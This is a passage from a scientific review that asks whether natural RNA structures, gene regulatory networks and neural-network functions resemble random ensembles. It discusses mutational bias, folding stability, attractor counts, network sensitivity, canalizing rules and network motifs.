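Schaper and Louis argue that natural RNAs have the shapes of random sequences because a shape cannot spread until it has appeared, and rare shapes may take too long to appear. On a traditional view, which Manrubia and colleagues describe, the shapes should differ. A fitter type multiplies exponentially, so differences in fitness should far outweigh any difference in how often mutation produces each type.

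They calculate the waiting time for a population of N molecules, each L bases long, in which each base mutates with probability μ per generation. The population then produces about NLμ mutants per generation. If a fraction φ of mutations lead from the current shape to a particular new one, the median time until the new shape first appears is

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

For a million molecules of 20 bases with μ = 10^-5, there are 200 mutants per generation. A shape with φ = 10^-3 appears within about 3.5 generations, and one with φ = 10^-12 takes about 3.5 billion. The formula applies when the population is large and varied. If mutations are so rare that all the molecules are usually identical, a larger N doesn't shorten the wait, because the extra molecules only repeat the same search. The wait is still inversely proportional to φ.

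The fraction φ depends on the starting shape, but in RNA it is roughly proportional to the overall frequency of the new shape. However, single mutations from the shape that Schaper and Louis studied most closely, the third most frequent for sequences of 20 bases, never produce 2,580 of the other shapes, including some that are common overall.

Single mutations lead from this shape to 8,638 others. Schaper and Louis simulated a population of 100 molecules for two billion generations and recorded when each of these shapes first appeared. The most frequent took about a thousand generations. At the end, 3,705 of the accessible shapes, or 43 percent, had never appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than 10^13 generations. Large, varied populations would search much faster, so the absolute times are a poor guide to search times in nature. The ten-billion-fold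 difference in the time common and rare shapes take to appear is more general, because it comes from the genotype-phenotype map.

In another test, a population of 1,000 molecules, each 12 bases long, started with a shape from which 6.7 percent of mutations led to shape 1 and 0.15 percent to shape 2. Both shapes were fitter than the original. Shape 1 was much more likely to take over the population, even when shape 2 was much fitter.

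When mutations are rare, a shape's chance of winning is proportional to how often it arises multiplied by the probability that a single mutant takes over, which is about twice its fitness advantage. Shape 1 arises about 45 times as often as shape 2. If shape 1's advantage is 0.2 percent, as in the simulations, shape 2 needs an advantage of roughly 10 percent to have an even chance. Under the equilibrium formula, an extra advantage of only about 0.2 percent would make up for the 45-fold difference in a population of this size.

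The effect is weaker when there are few shapes to find. Goldbach and colleagues found that at 12 bases, only 47 shapes are the lowest-energy structure of any sequence. They assigned fitness values to these shapes at random and simulated evolution on the resulting landscapes. With the natural pairing rules, more than 80 percent of populations reached the highest peak, which shows that a strong bias need not keep a population from the best shape. This is consistent with the simulations at 20 bases, where there are over 11,000 shapes and their frequencies differ far more. According to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025), whether and how such biases steer evolution is still a subject of active research.

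### Why the first shape found might be good enough

The arrival of the frequent explains only part of the match with random sequences. If mutation supplies shapes in proportion to their frequency and evolution keeps the first one that works, the result is a sample from the conditioned ensemble. That sample will resemble the random ensemble only if a shape's chance of working is mostly unrelated to its frequency. For example, if only shapes with ten stems were useful, natural RNA would have ten stems, however long they took to evolve.

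Dingle and colleagues suggest that shapes good enough for biological purposes are common, and that once a population has such a shape, selection mainly refines the sequence. *The simple emergence of complex molecular function* (Manrubia, 2021) gives some reason to believe this. Short random chains mostly fold into a few simple shapes, such as hairpins (a stem closed by a loop). Some hairpin-like RNAs can help join strands, and hammerhead structures can cut them.

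The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA that cuts itself, is the best-known example of repeated evolution in RNA. It occurs in every major branch of life, and it emerged repeatedly in a laboratory experiment that selected random RNA for the ability to cut itself. Dingle and colleagues examined 13 natural hammerheads of 55 bases and found that about 10^23.9 sequences share a hammerhead's shape, close to the 10^23.4 that is typical for random sequences. They propose that evolution repeatedly finds the hammerhead more because it is easy to find than because it is fitter than other self-cutting RNAs. The number of sequences that share its shape fits this explanation, but a stronger test would be to find an equally good or better self-cutting RNA with a rare shape. They can say only that many such RNAs may exist.

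The match with random sequences is for a collection of thousands of natural RNAs with many different functions. How often a shape occurs among random sequences predicts how common it is in the whole collection, but may be a poor guide to the shape that a particular function requires.

### Folding stability

Although natural RNA molecules have typical shapes, Ghaddar and Dingle found that they are unusual in other ways. They counted structural features in natural and random molecules and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Given a randomly chosen molecule of each kind, both 1,000 bases long, the classifier would rate the natural one as more likely to be natural about 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The most useful features were the numbers of loops, base pairs and bulges (small interruptions on one side of a stem).

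Stability shows a clearer effect of selection. To measure it, researchers compare a natural sequence with shuffled copies of itself, which contain the same letters in a different order. If E is the lowest free energy of the natural sequence, then

Z = (E − average E of the shuffled copies) / (standard deviation of E among the shuffled copies)

A lower energy means a more stable fold. If a natural molecule has an energy of −40 and its shuffled copies average −30 with a standard deviation of 5, Z is −2.

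Higgs (1993), in *RNA secondary structure*, found that tRNA folds with significantly lower energy than random sequences of the same length and composition. But a stem's energy depends on which base pairs are next to each other, so a fair comparison also has to preserve how often each two-letter sequence occurs. An earlier study had found that 51 messenger RNAs (mRNAs), which carry the instructions for proteins, were more stable than shuffled copies that preserved only the letter counts. Workman and Krogh (1999), in *No evidence that mRNAs have lower folding free energies than random sequences*, compared 46 of them with random sequences that also preserved the two-letter frequencies, and found no significant difference.

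Most non-coding RNA still stands out under this stricter control. In *A comparison of RNA folding measures*, Freyhult, Gardner and Moulton (2005) made 500 shuffled copies of each sequence in 13 groups of non-coding RNA. Twelve groups were significantly more stable than the shuffled sequences. The exception was one type of hammerhead, which had only 16 sequences. Messenger RNA again showed no difference. Clote, Ferré and colleagues reached the same general conclusion about RNAs that depend on their structure in *Structural RNA has lower folding energy than random RNA*. For most families, the difference in stability is small. *From Structure Prediction to Genomic Screens for Novel Non-Coding RNAs* (2011) explains that this difference is of little use by itself for finding new RNA genes, because almost any sequence folds into some structure.

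MicroRNA precursors, the hairpins from which cells cut short pieces of RNA that regulate genes, have much lower folding energies than random sequences, which means they are more stable. *Evidence that microRNA precursors, unlike other non-coding RNAs, have lower folding energies than random sequences* (Bonnet, Wuyts and colleagues, 2004) reported a considerable difference for the precursors but none for tRNA or ribosomal RNA. Freyhult and colleagues confirmed the result for the precursors, but found that tRNA and ribosomal RNA are also more stable than random sequences. *Unique folding of Precursor MicroRNAs* compared a much larger collection of 2,241 precursors from 41 species with 12,387 other non-coding RNAs and with artificial sequences, and the precursors differed significantly from both.

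Many sequences fold into the same shape, but some are more stable in it than others. If stability helps a molecule work, selection can favour the more stable sequences without changing the shape. The slight excess of base pairs that Dingle and colleagues found in natural RNA may be a sign of this. Random sequences therefore predict the shapes of natural RNA well but underestimate its stability, badly so for microRNA precursors.

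MicroRNA precursors may also be an exception in their robustness to mutation. *Combination of measures distinguishes pre-miRNAs from other stem-loops* cites evidence that their structures are usually robust, possibly because they evolved to be. Selection could therefore have changed robustness in some RNA families, even though natural RNA as a whole is about as robust as random sequences.

Even where selection has made natural RNA more stable than shuffled sequences, its stability remains well below the maximum. *RNAdualPF* (2016) used a program of the same name to average over all the sequences that could form a given structure, giving more weight to those that hold it firmly. It found that natural molecules were less stable than this average.

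## Are real gene regulatory networks typical of random ones?

Biologists cannot compare natural and random gene networks as directly as natural and random RNA, because nobody knows completely which genes regulate which in any cell, or by what rules. Instead, they have compared the number of cell types with the number of attractors in random networks, studied how disturbances spread in published models of small circuits, and deleted genes from yeast.

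### The square-root prediction

In *Metabolic stability and epigenesis in randomly constructed genetic nets* (1969), Kauffman predicted how the number of cell types would grow with the number of genes. In his simulations, the number of attractors in a random network grew as about the square root of the number of genes. If attractors are cell types, an organism with four times as many genes should have about twice as many cell types. Kauffman used DNA per cell as a stand-in for the number of genes. According to Bornholdt and Kauffman, the number of cell types in his data rose as roughly the 0.67 power of DNA content, compared with the predicted 0.5.

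The simulations turned out to be wrong. Kauffman had looked for attractors by running each network from up to 200 random states and recording where it ended up. The states that lead to an attractor are called its basin, and the chance that a random start finds the attractor equals the basin's share of all states. With 200 starts, the chance of finding an attractor is 87 percent if its basin covers 1 percent of the states, but only 0.02 percent if it covers one state in a million.

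In *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, Samuelsson and Troein (2003) avoided this problem by calculating the average number of cycles of each length. The easiest case is a steady state, which is a cycle of length one. In Kauffman's random networks of N genes, each gene's next state is equally likely to be on or off, so any particular state leads to itself with probability 1/2^N. There are 2^N states, so a network has one steady state on average, however many genes it has.

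For longer cycles, Samuelsson and Troein treated each gene's repeating pattern of on and off as a single unit and counted the sets of patterns that a network would reproduce. In large networks with two inputs per gene, the average number of cycles of length 3 grows as the cube root of N. For length 5 it grows as N, for length 7 as N³, and for length 11 as N³¹. The average number of attractors grows faster than any power of N, because for each power there is a cycle length whose average count grows faster.

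They also reproduced the old result that, with 100 starts per network, the number of attractors found closely follows the square root of N. With 1,000 starts, the number found grew roughly in proportion to N, as an earlier study had reported. They estimate, by an extrapolation they admit is wild, that the true number grows as e^(0.3√N). For 10,000 genes, that would be about ten trillion attractors, compared with 100 under the square-root rule.

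The prediction failed because it was wrong about the random networks themselves, not because of selection. Random starting states are more likely to lead to attractors with large basins, just as random RNA sequences are more likely to fold into shapes that many sequences share.

Fink and Sheldon (2023), in *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*, proved even faster growth for a simpler network, in which each gene has one input. The network consists of loops of genes with branching chains attached. Only the genes in the loops affect the number of attractors, and each of these copies or inverts its input. The average number of attractors grows as (2/√e)^N, or about 1.213^N. Many researchers believe that networks with two inputs per gene behave similarly. Fink and Sheldon suggest that, if so, the number of attractors in those networks also grows exponentially, but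 they have not proved this.

The average can also be very different from the typical value. A one-input network of 1,000 genes has about 40 genes in loops on average, and 40 such genes allow at most 2^40 attractors, or about a trillion. But Fink and Sheldon's lower bound puts the average number of attractors above 10^57, because rare networks with hundreds of genes in loops have enormous numbers of attractors. A frequency argument requires the typical number, but in large one-input networks even that grows faster than any power of N, so the square-root rule still fails.

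Bornholdt and Kauffman defend the rule differently. They argue that the early simulations missed only attractors with tiny basins, and that random fluctuations in a cell would quickly push it out of those. They cite a 2005 study in which genes update at different times and another that adds noise to a related type of network. By their account, both studies again give roughly square-root growth.

This argument is reasonable for cells, since a cell type has to survive molecular noise. But it changes the prediction from the number of attractors to the number that survive noise, which depends on how much noise there is and how it acts. The original agreement was also partly luck, because Kauffman would have found a different rule if he had used many more starting states.

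The revised prediction fits the data only loosely. The number of regulatory genes grows as about the 1.26 power of the total number of genes. Bornholdt and Kauffman therefore multiply 0.5 by 1.26 and predict that the number of cell types should grow as the 0.63 power of DNA content. The observed exponent is 0.88, with no published margin of error. For a thousandfold increase in DNA, the predicted exponent gives about 78 times as many cell types, while the observed exponent gives about 440 times.

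Bornholdt and Kauffman also note that 81,000 functional genes would give humans about 285 cell types, close to the usual count. This calculation takes the square root of the number of all functional genes, but the exponent of 0.63 comes from taking the square root of the number of regulatory genes alone, which would give fewer cell types. They find it remarkable that the number of cell types follows a power law, and doubt that selection would have acted to produce one. Even so, a rising power law with an exponent somewhere between 0.5 and 1 is weak evidence for any particular ensemble.

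### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

We can also compare real and random networks by disturbing them. Suppose we flip one gene, from on to off or off to on, and let the network take one step. The average sensitivity is the number of genes that then differ from what they would have been without the flip, averaged over every gene we could flip and every possible starting state.

It equals the average sensitivity of the genes. A gene's sensitivity is the number of its inputs that would change its next state if flipped, averaged over all combinations of inputs. Suppose a gene turns on only if two inputs are both on. If both are on, flipping either one changes the result. If only one is on, only flipping the other does. If both are off, no single flip does. The four cases give 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the gene's sensitivity is 1. A gene that turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on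 has a sensitivity of 2, because every flip changes the result. A gene that ignores its inputs has a sensitivity of 0.

For random rules there is a simple formula. Let p be the probability that a rule's output is on for any given combination of inputs. Flipping an input changes the output if one of the two combinations gives on and the other gives off, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). With K inputs, the expected sensitivity is therefore

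s = 2p(1 − p)K

In a very large random network, a disturbance dies out if s is below 1 and spreads through much of the network if s is above 1. Researchers call these regimes ordered and chaotic, and call a network with s = 1 critical. If on and off are equally likely, s is K/2, so Kauffman's networks with two inputs per gene are critical. Networks with four inputs per gene are chaotic unless the rules strongly favour one output. They become critical when p is about 0.15 or 0.85.

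Many researchers expect living cells to be near the critical point between order and chaos, and Kauffman suggested that selection would bring gene networks there. A strongly ordered network would barely respond to signals, while a chaotic one could not keep a stable state.

### Sensitivity in published models

In *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks*, Daniels, Kim and colleagues (2018) calculated the average sensitivity of each of 66 published Boolean models from the Cell Collective database. The final version, *Criticality distinguishes the ensemble of biological regulatory networks*, covers 67. The models have between 5 and 321 nodes and describe processes such as cell division, cell death and cell migration. All of them had average sensitivities near 1.

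Daniels and colleagues found that real networks reach the same sensitivity as Kauffman's random ones, but in a different way. For each model, they generated 100 random networks with the same number of links and the same overall tendency of genes to be on. These networks were usually much more chaotic than the original. Someone who knew only the average number of inputs and the average bias of the rules, which is roughly what Kauffman knew in 1969, would have wrongly expected the real networks to be much more chaotic than they are.

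One reason is that genes with many inputs tend to have more biased rules. Suppose half the genes in a network have two inputs and p = 1/2, while the other half have six inputs and p = 1/8. The formula gives sensitivities of 1 and 1.31, so the network's average is 1.16. If we instead put the average number of inputs, 4, and the average value of p(1 − p) into the formula, we get 1.44. Daniels and colleagues correct for this by adding 2C, where C is the covariance between K and p(1 − p). Here C is negative, and the correction lowers the estimate to 1.16.

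They then made the random networks more realistic by keeping each gene's inputs and bias and changing only its logical rule. The sensitivities moved closer to 1 but were still often too high. The best match came from random networks that also had the same number of canalizing functions as the original. A canalizing function is a rule in which one value of one input fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are.

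Daniels and colleagues suggest that evolution tunes the interactions of individual genes to keep the whole network near the critical point. Their comparison shows that the models are atypical of random networks with the same averages, but not whether selection acted on sensitivity itself or on something else that happens to affect it.

### What happens after the first step

Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, studied 72 models from the same database and reached a different conclusion. They don't dispute that many of the models have sensitivities near 1, but they object that average sensitivity describes only the first step of a disturbance's spread. In a very large random network, that step is enough to tell whether the disturbance will eventually spread or die out, but this need not be true of a small, non-random network.

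Park and colleagues also argue that earlier studies gave too much weight to source nodes, which represent conditions outside the modelled circuit, such as the presence of a nutrient or hormone. A source node keeps whatever value it has, so flipping one changes the network permanently. More than 75 percent of random networks have no source nodes, compared with only nine of the 72 models. When Park and colleagues flipped only the other nodes, sensitivities shifted well into the ordered range. In a model of gut bacteria, for example, sensitivity fell from about 1 to about 0.39.

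They introduced a quantity called fragility to measure long-term effects. They ran a network with and without a flipped gene, found the proportion of time each gene was on in the long run, and added up the differences between the two runs. Fragility is the average of this sum over many starting states and flips. Because it compares long-run averages, differences in timing don't affect it.

The three-gene network from the start of this report, whose sensitivity is exactly 1, shows why this matters. From state 100 it alternates between 100 and 010. If we flip B at the start, the network goes through 110, 111 and 101 and then rejoins the same loop, but out of step with the original run. From then on, A and B always differ between the two runs, even though each gene is on for the same proportion of the time in both.

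Averaged over all 24 combinations of a starting state and a flip, 1.08 genes differ at any given time in the long run, but the fragility is only 0.25. Most of the lasting difference is in timing. The fragility comes entirely from flips that move the network between the loop and the state with all genes off.

A model of the cell cycle in the plant *Arabidopsis* shows the same effect more strongly. Its sensitivity is over 1.2, and if all its genes update together, an average of more than 1.7 genes still differ long after a disturbance. But the model has only one attractor, a cycle in which all 14 genes switch on and off, so the disturbance only shifts the cycle's timing, and the model's fragility is zero. With source nodes held fixed, just two of the 72 models had a fragility above 1. One describes the development of human sex organs, and the other colon cancer associated with inflammation.

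Park and colleagues checked whether the disturbed and undisturbed networks ended with the same genes permanently on, permanently off and oscillating. In every model, at most just over 20 percent of flips to ordinary nodes changed this pattern. Their measures changed little when genes updated one at a time in random order, although the order of updating had a large effect on a few models.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different properties. Average sensitivity describes a network's immediate response, including to outside signals, while fragility describes whether the circuit recovers from an internal disturbance. Fragility is more relevant to Kauffman's argument because he identifies cell types with long-term behaviour. Ignoring timing seems sensible when a cell is merely at a different stage of its cycle, but it could hide a harmful delay in a process that depends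 on precise timing.

Park and colleagues do not conclude that whole cells are far from the critical point. Each of their models covers one process, and its source nodes often stand for activity elsewhere in the cell. If those nodes were connected to other circuits, disturbances could travel further than in any single model.

This is a problem for Kauffman's view that once selection has made networks critical, their other typical properties follow. One of these is the stability that his account of branching development relies on. Bornholdt and Kauffman report that a typical critical random network returns to the same attractor after about 90 percent of single-gene flips. But a sensitivity of 1 does not show that a small biological network shares these properties, because sensitivity had no clear relationship with fragility in Park and colleagues' models.

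### Deleting genes from yeast

Researchers can compare real networks with random ones, without relying on a model of a particular circuit, by deleting a single yeast gene and counting how many others become noticeably more or less active. In a critical network, most deletions should affect few genes and a small number should affect very many, with the frequency of deletions that affect n genes falling as n to the power −1.5. Two early analyses of 154 deletions found this pattern.

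*Dynamical Criticality in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2018) analysed a much larger set of deletions and concluded that the yeast network is slightly ordered but close to critical. According to Bornholdt and Kauffman, the set contained 1,200 deletions and the paper estimated the sensitivity at 0.89. If each affected gene changed 0.89 others on average, a deletion would affect about nine genes in total, including the deleted one, before the effects died out.

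This is better evidence about the whole cell than a collection of small circuits would be, but the estimate is indirect. Gene activity varies continuously, so the researchers had to choose how large a change counts as an effect, and they used the theory of random Boolean networks to convert the number of affected genes into a sensitivity. They also studied only one species. The result fits the suggestion that whole cells are closer to critical than their separate parts, but does not prove it.

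### Canalizing rules

The models differ most clearly from Kauffman's random networks in their logical rules. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which proteins X and Y can each switch on a gene unless a repressor, Z, blocks the machinery that reads it. The rule, (X OR Y) AND NOT Z, is canalizing because the gene is off whenever Z is present, regardless of X and Y.

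If Z is absent, the remaining rule is X OR Y, so the gene is on whenever X is present. If X is absent too, the output depends only on Y. A rule is nested canalizing if we can order its inputs so that each one can fix the output when the earlier ones have not. A rule that turns a gene on when exactly one of X and Y is present is not canalizing at all, because neither input can fix the output alone.

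Nested canalizing rules quickly become rare as the number of inputs increases.

| Inputs | All possible rules | Nested canalizing rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 736 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 10,624 | 0.00025% |

Kadelka and colleagues searched the biomedical literature for Boolean models whose rules experts had chosen by hand. After removing near-duplicates and unsuitable models, they had 122, containing 5,112 rules. They could analyse 5,110 of these rules, and 4,827 (94.4 percent) were nested canalizing.

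The overall percentage somewhat oversimplifies the contrast, because the average model has only 2.56 regulators per gene, and nested canalizing rules are common among rules with so few inputs. Every one-input rule that uses its input is nested canalizing, as are eight of the ten two-input rules that use both inputs. Genes with many regulators provide stronger evidence, because most of their rules were also highly canalizing, even though such rules are a tiny fraction of those possible. Even the rules that were not canalizing in the strict sense depended on small groups of inputs more than random rules do.

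Canalizing rules help explain why networks with many inputs are not chaotic. A gene that turns on only when all five of its inputs are on has a sensitivity of 0.31, because flipping an input matters only if the other four are on. A random five-input rule with no bias has an expected sensitivity of 2.5. Under the usual sampling method, nested canalizing rules have an average sensitivity of 1 for any number of inputs. *Uniform sampling of canalizing Boolean functions reveals hidden biases in Boolean network analysis* (Ghosh and Kadelka, 2026) shows that this average approaches 1.183 if every distinct rule is equally likely.

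Kadelka and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 1.0014 (standard deviation 0.09) in 120 of the surveyed models. The old formula, which uses only average connectivity and bias, had a correlation of just 0.31 with the actual sensitivities. Including the covariance raised the correlation to 0.49, and a formula that weights each input by how often it is needed to determine the output reached 0.95. Sensitivity therefore depends much less on the number of links than on how the genes use them.

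### How far the models can be trusted

The experts who wrote these models may have introduced some of the regularity themselves. Kadelka and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. A gene with ten regulators has 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, far more than biologists normally test, so the modeller usually has to work out a rule from a few experiments and some knowledge of the molecules involved.

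The easiest way to write such a rule is to name each regulator once and join the names with AND, OR and NOT. With up to three regulators, every rule written this way is nested canalizing. The simplest exceptions have four regulators, such as (W AND X) OR (Y AND Z). A modeller could therefore produce many nested canalizing rules without any evidence that the real genes work that way.

Some of the published rules look more like informal summaries than measurements. Kadelka and colleagues found that 215 of the 12,514 listed regulators had no effect on the gene they supposedly regulate. For instance, (X AND Y) OR X is the same as X, so Y makes no difference. One rule listed 12 inputs but always gave the same output. These mistakes affected only 2.3 percent of the rules, too few to explain the main result, but they show that modellers don't always check what their formulas do.

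The choice of circuits could also bias the results. Of the 122 models, 93 describe animals, and most other kinds of organism have too few models to show whether they differ. Researchers study circuits that matter for disease or development and that already seem to have understandable behaviour. One gene, *AKT*, appears in 33 of the models. A later review, *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2025), adds that models with interesting properties may be easier to publish, and that some researchers assume nested canalization when they infer a network's rules from data. The 2024 survey excluded models whose rules came entirely from automated inference, which reduces this last problem but does not remove the preferences of human modellers.

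The surveys are also not independent. Half of the models that Kadelka and colleagues used are in the Cell Collective, the database that Daniels and colleagues and Park and colleagues used. Agreement among the three is therefore weak evidence against errors that the models have in common. The yeast deletions support the claim that real networks are not chaotic, but they do not show which logical rules the genes follow. Biologists would need to measure a gene's response to many combinations of its regulators, or build artificial circuits with different rules and compare how they behave.

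Modellers' habits probably don't explain all of the excess, because canalizing rules often match known molecular mechanisms, such as a repressor that blocks a gene whatever its activators do. But even if the excess is real, selection may not have caused it. Kadelka's review describes three possible explanations. Selection may favour canalizing rules because they make organisms robust, or because they let hidden genetic variation build up, which later helps a population adapt. Or the chemistry of gene regulation may produce such rules naturally.

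The third explanation is that DNA and proteins, which mutations change, may produce some logical rules far more easily than others. Kauffman's original ensemble gives every rule the same probability, so gene networks could be very unlike it and still be typical of the networks that mutation produces before selection acts.

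## How much depends on what is counted as random?

Kauffman gave every logical rule the same probability, but there are other ways to define a random gene network. We can often sample the same set in more than one natural way, and the results can differ a great deal. Suppose we pick random points in a disc. If equal areas have equal chances, about a quarter of the points fall less than half a radius from the centre. If we instead draw a direction and a distance from the centre, each uniformly, about half of them do. Someone who compared real points with the wrong sample could mistake the difference for an effect of selection.

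### Counting rules or counting descriptions

The usual way of drawing random nested canalizing rules has this problem. We can write such a rule as an ordered list of inputs, each with a deciding value and an output. The rule returns the output listed for the first input that is at its deciding value. If no input is, it returns the opposite of the last output on the list.

Programs normally draw the order, the deciding values and the outputs at random. For four inputs there are 24 orders, 16 sets of deciding values and 16 sets of outputs, which makes 6,144 checklists. But there are only 736 nested canalizing rules with four inputs, so different checklists must often describe the same rule.

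Some rules have far more checklists than others. The rule W AND X AND Y AND Z has 48. Any input that is off turns the gene off, so we can check the inputs in any of 24 orders. We can also write the last step in two ways, because "off if Z is off, otherwise on" means the same as "on if Z is on, otherwise off". The rule W AND (X OR (Y AND Z)) has only four checklists, because W has to come first and X second. Only Y and Z can change places, and we can again write the last step in two ways.

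Ghosh and Kadelka group the inputs of a rule into layers. A layer is a run of neighbouring inputs on the checklist that fix the same output, and their order within the layer makes no difference. A rule with four inputs can have one of four layer structures, and the numbers of distinct rules with each structure are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 6 : 12.

| Layer sizes | Example | Distinct rules | Checklists per rule | Share when drawing checklists | Share when drawing rules | Average sensitivity |
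|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | W AND X AND Y AND Z | 32 | 48 | 25% | 4.3% | 0.5 |
| 1, 3 | W AND (X OR Y OR Z) | 128 | 12 | 25% | 17.4% | 1.25 |
| 2, 2 | W AND X AND (Y OR Z) | 192 | 8 | 25% | 26.1% | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | W AND (X OR (Y AND Z)) | 384 | 4 | 25% | 52.2% | 1.25 |

Drawing checklists gives each structure the same share, although one contains 12 times as many rules as another. If the aim is to sample rules evenly, this method produces too many of the least sensitive ones. Averaging the last column with equal shares gives the familiar sensitivity of 1, so that value is partly a product of the sampling method. Weighting the column by the number of rules gives 1.15. This weighted average is 1 for two inputs and 1.125 for three, and it approaches the limit of 1.183 mentioned earlier as the number of inputs grows.

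The difference also affects whole networks. Ghosh and Kadelka generated 10,000 networks of 12 genes by each method, for each number of inputs per gene from two to six. The networks built from random checklists had fewer attractors and shorter cycles, and more often reached the same attractor after a single gene was flipped. A researcher who compared them with Kauffman's networks would attribute all of this extra order to canalization, although some of it came from the way the rules were drawn.

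Ghosh and Kadelka then took the rules with three, four and five inputs from the 122 published models in the earlier survey and compared them with both kinds of random sample. The excess of the least sensitive structures was much larger when measured against an even sample of rules. For four-input rules with a single layer, the share expected by chance drops from 25 to 4.3 percent, so the estimated excess grows almost sixfold, whatever the models contain. For five-input rules with a single layer, it grows about 21-fold.

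This moves the models further from chance, but it is not new evidence that selection is the cause, because modellers' habits could also favour the least sensitive rules.

### Shuffled wiring

Researchers who study networks have argued about a similar choice for two decades. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) looked for small wiring patterns that are significantly more common in a real network than in randomized versions of it, and called these patterns motifs. One example is the feedforward loop, in which gene X regulates gene Y and both regulate gene Z.

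To randomize a network, a program picks two links, say from gene A to gene B and from gene C to gene D, and swaps their targets, so that A regulates D and C regulates B. It repeats this thousands of times. Every gene keeps its original number of incoming and outgoing links, but which gene regulates which becomes random.

The known regulatory network of the bacterium *E. coli* contained 40 feedforward loops, compared with an average of 7 in the shuffled networks (standard deviation 3). Yeast had 70, compared with 11 (standard deviation 4). The excess was proportionally smaller among the nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*, which had 125 loops, compared with 90 (standard deviation 10). Milo and colleagues suggested that the loop might help process information, for example by responding only to signals that last. Many later researchers took an excess of a motif as evidence that selection had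 favoured it.

In *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (2004), Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues objected that the shuffled networks were the wrong comparison. A worm's nerve cells connect mostly to cells nearby. If X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, X is probably fairly close to Z, so triangles of connections form easily. Shuffling ignores distance, so it breaks up these triangles.

To show how much this matters, they placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. The procedure did not select for any motif. They then examined three patterns that the earlier study had found to be unusually common in the worm. All three were also significantly more common in the grid network than in 2,000 shuffled versions of it.

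This is a good explanation for the worm, which had the smallest excess of feedforward loops. It does not apply to bacteria and yeast, and Artzy-Randrup and colleagues say that a comparison based on distance would not suit gene networks. Some gene networks have a few nodes with very many links. For networks like these, they tried another random process, in which they added nodes one at a time and connected each new node preferentially to nodes that already had many links.

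When every link ran from the older node to the newer one, feedforward loops were always significantly more common than in the shuffled networks. When the direction of each link was random, they were significantly less common. One reason is that links from old to new cannot form a circle, so every triangle is a feedforward loop, whereas shuffling can turn some triangles into circles. By the usual reasoning, evolution favoured the loop in the first set of networks and opposed it in the second, but neither set had undergone any selection. The experiment did not test whether real gene networks grow in either of these ways.

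Selection can also produce the pattern without acting on the loop itself. In *Motif statistics of artificially evolved and biological networks*, Danacı, Anıl and Erzan (2014) evolved populations of 1,000 networks with seven genes each. In every generation, they copied half the networks whose attractors had an average length of two states or less, exchanged the ends of two links in each copy, and deleted the same number of networks at random. After 400 generations, the populations that started with dense wiring had an average attractor length of 1.6, compared with 3.5 in randomized versions of the same networks.

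Although the fitness rule did not include wiring patterns, the evolved networks had extra feedforward loops and few feedback loops, in which three genes regulate one another in a circle. More than two thirds of the populations reproduced the main features of the motif profiles of yeast and the bacteria *E. coli* and *B. subtilis*. Selection for short attractors probably removed feedback loops because they tend to lengthen cycles or create additional stable states.

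The match is less close than it sounds. The standard method shuffles a network while preserving the number of links each gene has. These networks were so small that this often gave back a network already in the population, so Danacı and colleagues preserved only the total number of links. An excess over that baseline could partly reflect how the links were distributed among the genes. They also represented each organism by the most densely connected core of its network, and they note that the statistics of the whole networks differ significantly from those of the cores. In a companion paper, *Metanetworks of artificially evolved regulatory networks* (2014), Danacı and Erzan say that they use the algorithm as a general optimizer and do not claim to model how gene networks evolved.

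Comparison with shuffled networks shows only that the number of links each gene has is not enough to explain an excess of feedforward loops. The excess could result from selection for the loop, from selection for another property that depends on the loop, or from the way the network grew.

### Random functions and random weights

For neural networks, one can either treat all functions as equally likely or draw the weights at random. With three on-off inputs, there are eight input combinations, and a function assigns "on" or "off" to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions. Suppose all of them are equally likely, and a learner sees the correct outputs for six combinations and then picks at random from the functions that fit. Four functions fit, one for each way of filling in the two missing outputs. For either unseen combination, two of the four give "on" and two give "off", so the learner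 is right half the time, whatever the true function is. More examples or more inputs would not help, because when all functions are equally likely, the outputs already seen carry no information about the others.

Random weights behave very differently, even in a single neuron. Consider a neuron that turns on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero, with inputs of 0 or 1 and weights drawn from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. Unlike the neuron at the start of the report, it has no constant term b. If both weights are negative, it never turns on. If both are positive, it turns on for three of the four combinations of inputs. If one is positive and one is negative, it turns on for two combinations when the positive weight is larger in size and for one when it is smaller. These four cases are equally likely, so the neuron has the same chance of turning on for zero, one, two or three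 combinations.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for any number of inputs n, the number of input combinations that turn a random neuron on is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Once the sizes of the weights are fixed, each of the 2^n ways of choosing their signs turns the neuron on for a different number of combinations, so each number has probability 1/2^n. With seven inputs, one random neuron in 128 never turns on. In a uniform sample of functions of seven inputs, the same constant function has a probability of 1/2^128, about 3 × 10^-39.

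A single neuron can compute only a small fraction of the possible functions, which could explain its preference. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) therefore studied a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, which can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random settings of its weights and counted how often each function appeared. They measured a function's complexity by running a compression algorithm on its 128 outputs, written in a row. The algorithm needs fewer new patterns to describe a regular sequence than an irregular one. All of the most frequent functions were simple.

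The frequencies followed a smooth curve. If that curve continues through all the functions, the most common function is about 10^39 times as likely as the rarest. Ten billion draws can cover only about the first ten of these orders of magnitude, so most of the range is extrapolated.

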